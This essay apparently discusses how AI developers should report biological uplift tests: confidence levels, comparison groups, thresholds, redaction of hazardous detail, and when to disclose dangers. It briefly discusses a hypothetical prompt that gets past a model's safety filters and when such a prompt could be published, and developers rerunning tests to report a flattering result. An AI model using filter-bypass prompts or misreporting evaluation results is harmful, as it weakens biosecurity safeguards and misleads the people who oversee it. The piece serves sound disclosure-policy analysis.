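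*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal significance tests for uplift studies. It argues that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer and would learn more from a description of how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions are useful, but developers have to decide whether to release a model, which requires some estimate of the size of the effect.

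Real trials can also lead to contradictory headlines. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial with 153 novices that CSIS cites. In that trial, 5.2 percent of the people with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. This result could lead to the headline "AI makes novices worse". But when the researchers pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

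Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They reported both results and the range in their abstract, and warned against using the trial to estimate the worst case. Someone who reads only "no significant difference" will miss all of this.

### The report, field by field

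The developer in the example could fit the rest of its public version on a page or two. Each field below helps prevent a mistake that someone has already made.

| Field | What the developer would print | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "We judge that the model may help novices with this exercise, but we could not establish that it does" | The Iraq white paper dropped "we judge" |
| Confidence | Low, because the test was small and covered one exercise | The December 2026 encryption statements gave no confidence level |
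| Dissent | One of three advisers, the only virologist, thinks the exercise was too easy to be informative | The Iraq white paper reduced the centrifuge experts to "some" |
| Comparison group | 20 novices with the internet but no AI, of whom 9 succeeded | AISI gave an odds ratio without either group's success rate |
| Sample | 40 students; two left early and count as failures; no other test of this kind on this model | The public heard that the Nth Country physicists had succeeded, but not how able they were |
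| Threshold and decision | 30 points, set before the test. "We cannot rule this out, so we will keep our biology filters on and run a larger test" | The spring 2025 model reports did not state what would have changed their conclusions |
| Kind of detail withheld, and why | Participants' conversations with the model, because they could help with more dangerous work; no results | Someone cut a sentence from the Smyth Report without marking the gap |
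| Who has seen the original | A named government institute and a named outside reviewer, each with its own signed statement | A journal wrongly reported that officials had approved the botulinum papers |
| Date of review | Tested in March; next review in September, or sooner if the model changes | California set no date for releasing the botulinum sequence |
| Corrections | A dated list, empty so far | Readers of METR's first review of Anthropic could not see which flaws the company had already fixed |

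The confidence field needs its reason attached, because people may otherwise take "low confidence" to mean "low risk".

The threshold comes from McCaslin and colleagues, who include a novice uplift of 30 points in a sample list of warning signs. A result of 15 points is below that threshold, but if the model's true effect were 30 points, a test of this size would still give a result of 15 or lower about one time in five.

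Printing the threshold beside the sample size also lets readers see that the test was badly planned. With nine successes in the comparison group, the interval would have excluded an uplift of 30 points only if the group with the model had done worse than the comparison group. It would have confirmed an uplift above 30 points only if all 20 people with the model had succeeded. Nearly every other result would have been inconclusive, so the developer needed to decide in advance how to respond to an inconclusive result.

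*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research institute GovAI in October 2026, recommends naming a response for each capability threshold. It also calls for a standard format for biological uplift results, because developers use different methods and baselines, which makes their tests hard to compare.

The developer would leave out the conversations, the prompts that got the most useful answers, and the stage of the work at which the model helped most. An attacker could copy the prompts and would know from the stage when to ask the model for help. The developer could still print one redacted sample task and note how long the main cuts are. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, the writer gives the length of two cuts, one of which removed four steps of a procedure, or about 600 words. Readers can then judge how demanding the task was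 without being able to carry it out.

Developers disagree about how much of an uplift study's method to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) advised keeping detailed methods private or within trusted networks. Eleven months later, Hong and colleagues published the methods of their uplift trial at length, after a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security had considered the risks and authorized publication. The forum had helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the board. The forum's members may have changed their minds, or made an exception because the trial did not involve a dangerous virus. Readers know who cleared the paper and which funders took part.

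A report needs a review date and a list of corrections because later analysis can change its findings, as it did for the same trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, people had to choose materials before starting the hands-on work. The original researchers counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. The new analysis found that 29 used both the right materials and the right method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on work rises from 21 percent to as much as 41 percent.

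The trial's main result stands, but its explanation changes. Some readers had concluded that novices failed because nobody can learn laboratory skills from text, a barrier that might remain however good the models become. Bad advice from the models is a much less reliable barrier, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants. Someone who relied on the original paper alone could therefore underestimate the risk from a model released nine months later.

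A developer that reports how well its filters work should say when it tested them, because safeguards can change without a change in the model's name. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology questions, some hazardous and some harmless, that SecureBio now puts to models regularly. SecureBio had found that the same model could respond differently to the same questions on different days. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions jumped from about 37 percent to 57 percent.

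### Whether to publish a single detail

Some details don't fit neatly into a field, so the developer has to decide one at a time whether to publish them. A reasonable rule is to publish a detail if it would help defenders and people checking the claim more than it would help attackers. The comparison should account for what is already public and how fast defenders can act.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, explain how to judge how much a detail would help attackers. A detail is very hazardous only if it adds significantly to the ability to do harm that is already widely available. If a project needs several pieces of knowledge, one piece matters less while many others are missing, and the hardest piece to discover matters most. That piece may be a practical knack rather than an experimental result. The hazard also depends on who the likely attackers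 are. A few sophisticated attackers can probably work out an easy detail themselves, but publicizing it could help many unskilled ones.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, say the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. To estimate the benefit to defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already know about the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how easily the solution would spread.

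The two papers disagree on one important point. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the argument that a publication adds only a little to the existing literature, or that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask what decision the whole field should make. Their worry is justified, because a hundred researchers who each add "only a little" could together publish a complete recipe. But a developer protects nobody by withholding a fact that is already in a standard textbook, so it can safely discount details that are already public in the same form. If a detail is new and builds on public ones, the developer should consider what an attacker could do with all of them together.

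Whether a report should include a dangerous detail often depends on how long defenders need to prepare. Suppose attackers would discover the detail on their own in two years. If it is a software flaw, the AI developer can tell the software's maker, wait for a fix, and publish once 90 percent of users have installed it. Attackers still learn of the flaw almost two years early, but they can use it against only a tenth of the machines, and programmers everywhere can learn from the mistake. If the detail is a way to make a virus more dangerous, and no vaccine or treatment exists, delaying publication by a few weeks protects nobody. Publishing it would give attackers two extra years in which everyone is vulnerable. Laboratories that could develop a vaccine may need the detail, but the developer can give it to them privately.

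A solution also has to reach people. Shevlane and Dafoe recall a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Owners could have solved the problem by replacing the whole system of locks, but they would have had to do this by hand in each building. The encryption weaknesses of December 2026 are similar because replacements exist but will take years to install.

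Secrecy is not always the better choice in biology. In 2001 Australian scientists published an experiment in which an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, and people feared that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. According to Lewis and colleagues, some experts thought the paper should never have appeared, while others credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs. The drug developers probably needed the warning more than the method. Lewis and colleagues think at least limited disclosure may have been better in the botulinum case. They usually treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, but they also highly value information that would settle the uncertainty, and California withheld that information.

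One report can contain some details that become safe to publish after a fix and others that stay dangerous. Suppose the developer finds a prompt that gets past its filters. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can fix the filter for everyone at once and publish the prompt later. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer cannot fix their copies, so the prompt stays useful to attackers for as long as the model is useful to them.

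The comparison may also shift as AI improves. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a new test of whether AI agents can recreate biological tools from limited public information. AISI expects them to get better at this. A developer should therefore treat anything that a widely available model could work out from public facts as "already public". As models improve, cutting one paragraph from a report will protect less than it used to, and an incomplete description may reveal more.

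### Objections to fuller reports

Developers could fill in every field and still mislead people. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this in their own standard by replacing vague questions with specific ones. They also had five people grade two real model reports to see whether their scores would be similar. But specific questions do not stop a developer from repeating a test and publishing only its preferred result. If the true effect in the invented test were 15 points, a developer that secretly ran the test five times would have about a 70 percent chance of getting at least one result in which the people with the model did no better than the others.

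This is why the sample field states that there was no other test of the kind. The developer could still lie, so it would be safer to register each test with an outside body before starting. A company might hide extra runs from that body too, but it would have to deceive a specific institution about a specific fact, which is much riskier than choosing a flattering number to report.

Fuller reports might also attract attackers' attention. Lewis and colleagues give two examples. When other countries publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took it as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons were useful, then developed and used them. Al-Qaeda later started a biological program because Americans seemed so worried about bioterrorism.

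In both cases, the alarm itself attracted attention. Developers already announce that their models may help people make weapons, so reporting a comparison group and a confidence interval would add little danger. The fair sentence about the invented test is also less likely to attract attackers than "a third more successes".

The objection has more force when a developer finds a danger that nobody else has thought of. The developer should then tell the people who can defend against it before telling the public, and should prove no more than necessary. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises taking as few steps as possible toward a real biological hazard, because a demonstration may spread more dangerous knowledge than a theory does. A developer also can't count on suppressing a finding at the last minute. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public argument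 over whether to release something can show attackers which approaches experts fear most.

False assurance is harder to guard against. A page with ten complete fields can make a weak test look rigorous. The invented test covers only novices who each attempt one harmless exercise alone, so it gives no information about experts or groups and very little about the other steps an attacker would have to take. Even the much larger trial by Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. The claim should therefore name the people tested, the exercise and the model version, so that it is hard to shorten to "the model is safe".

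It is uncertain whether all this would help ordinary readers or just give them more to skip. A developer could find out fairly cheaply by showing the full page to one randomly chosen group and only a headline to another, then asking both groups what the test had established.
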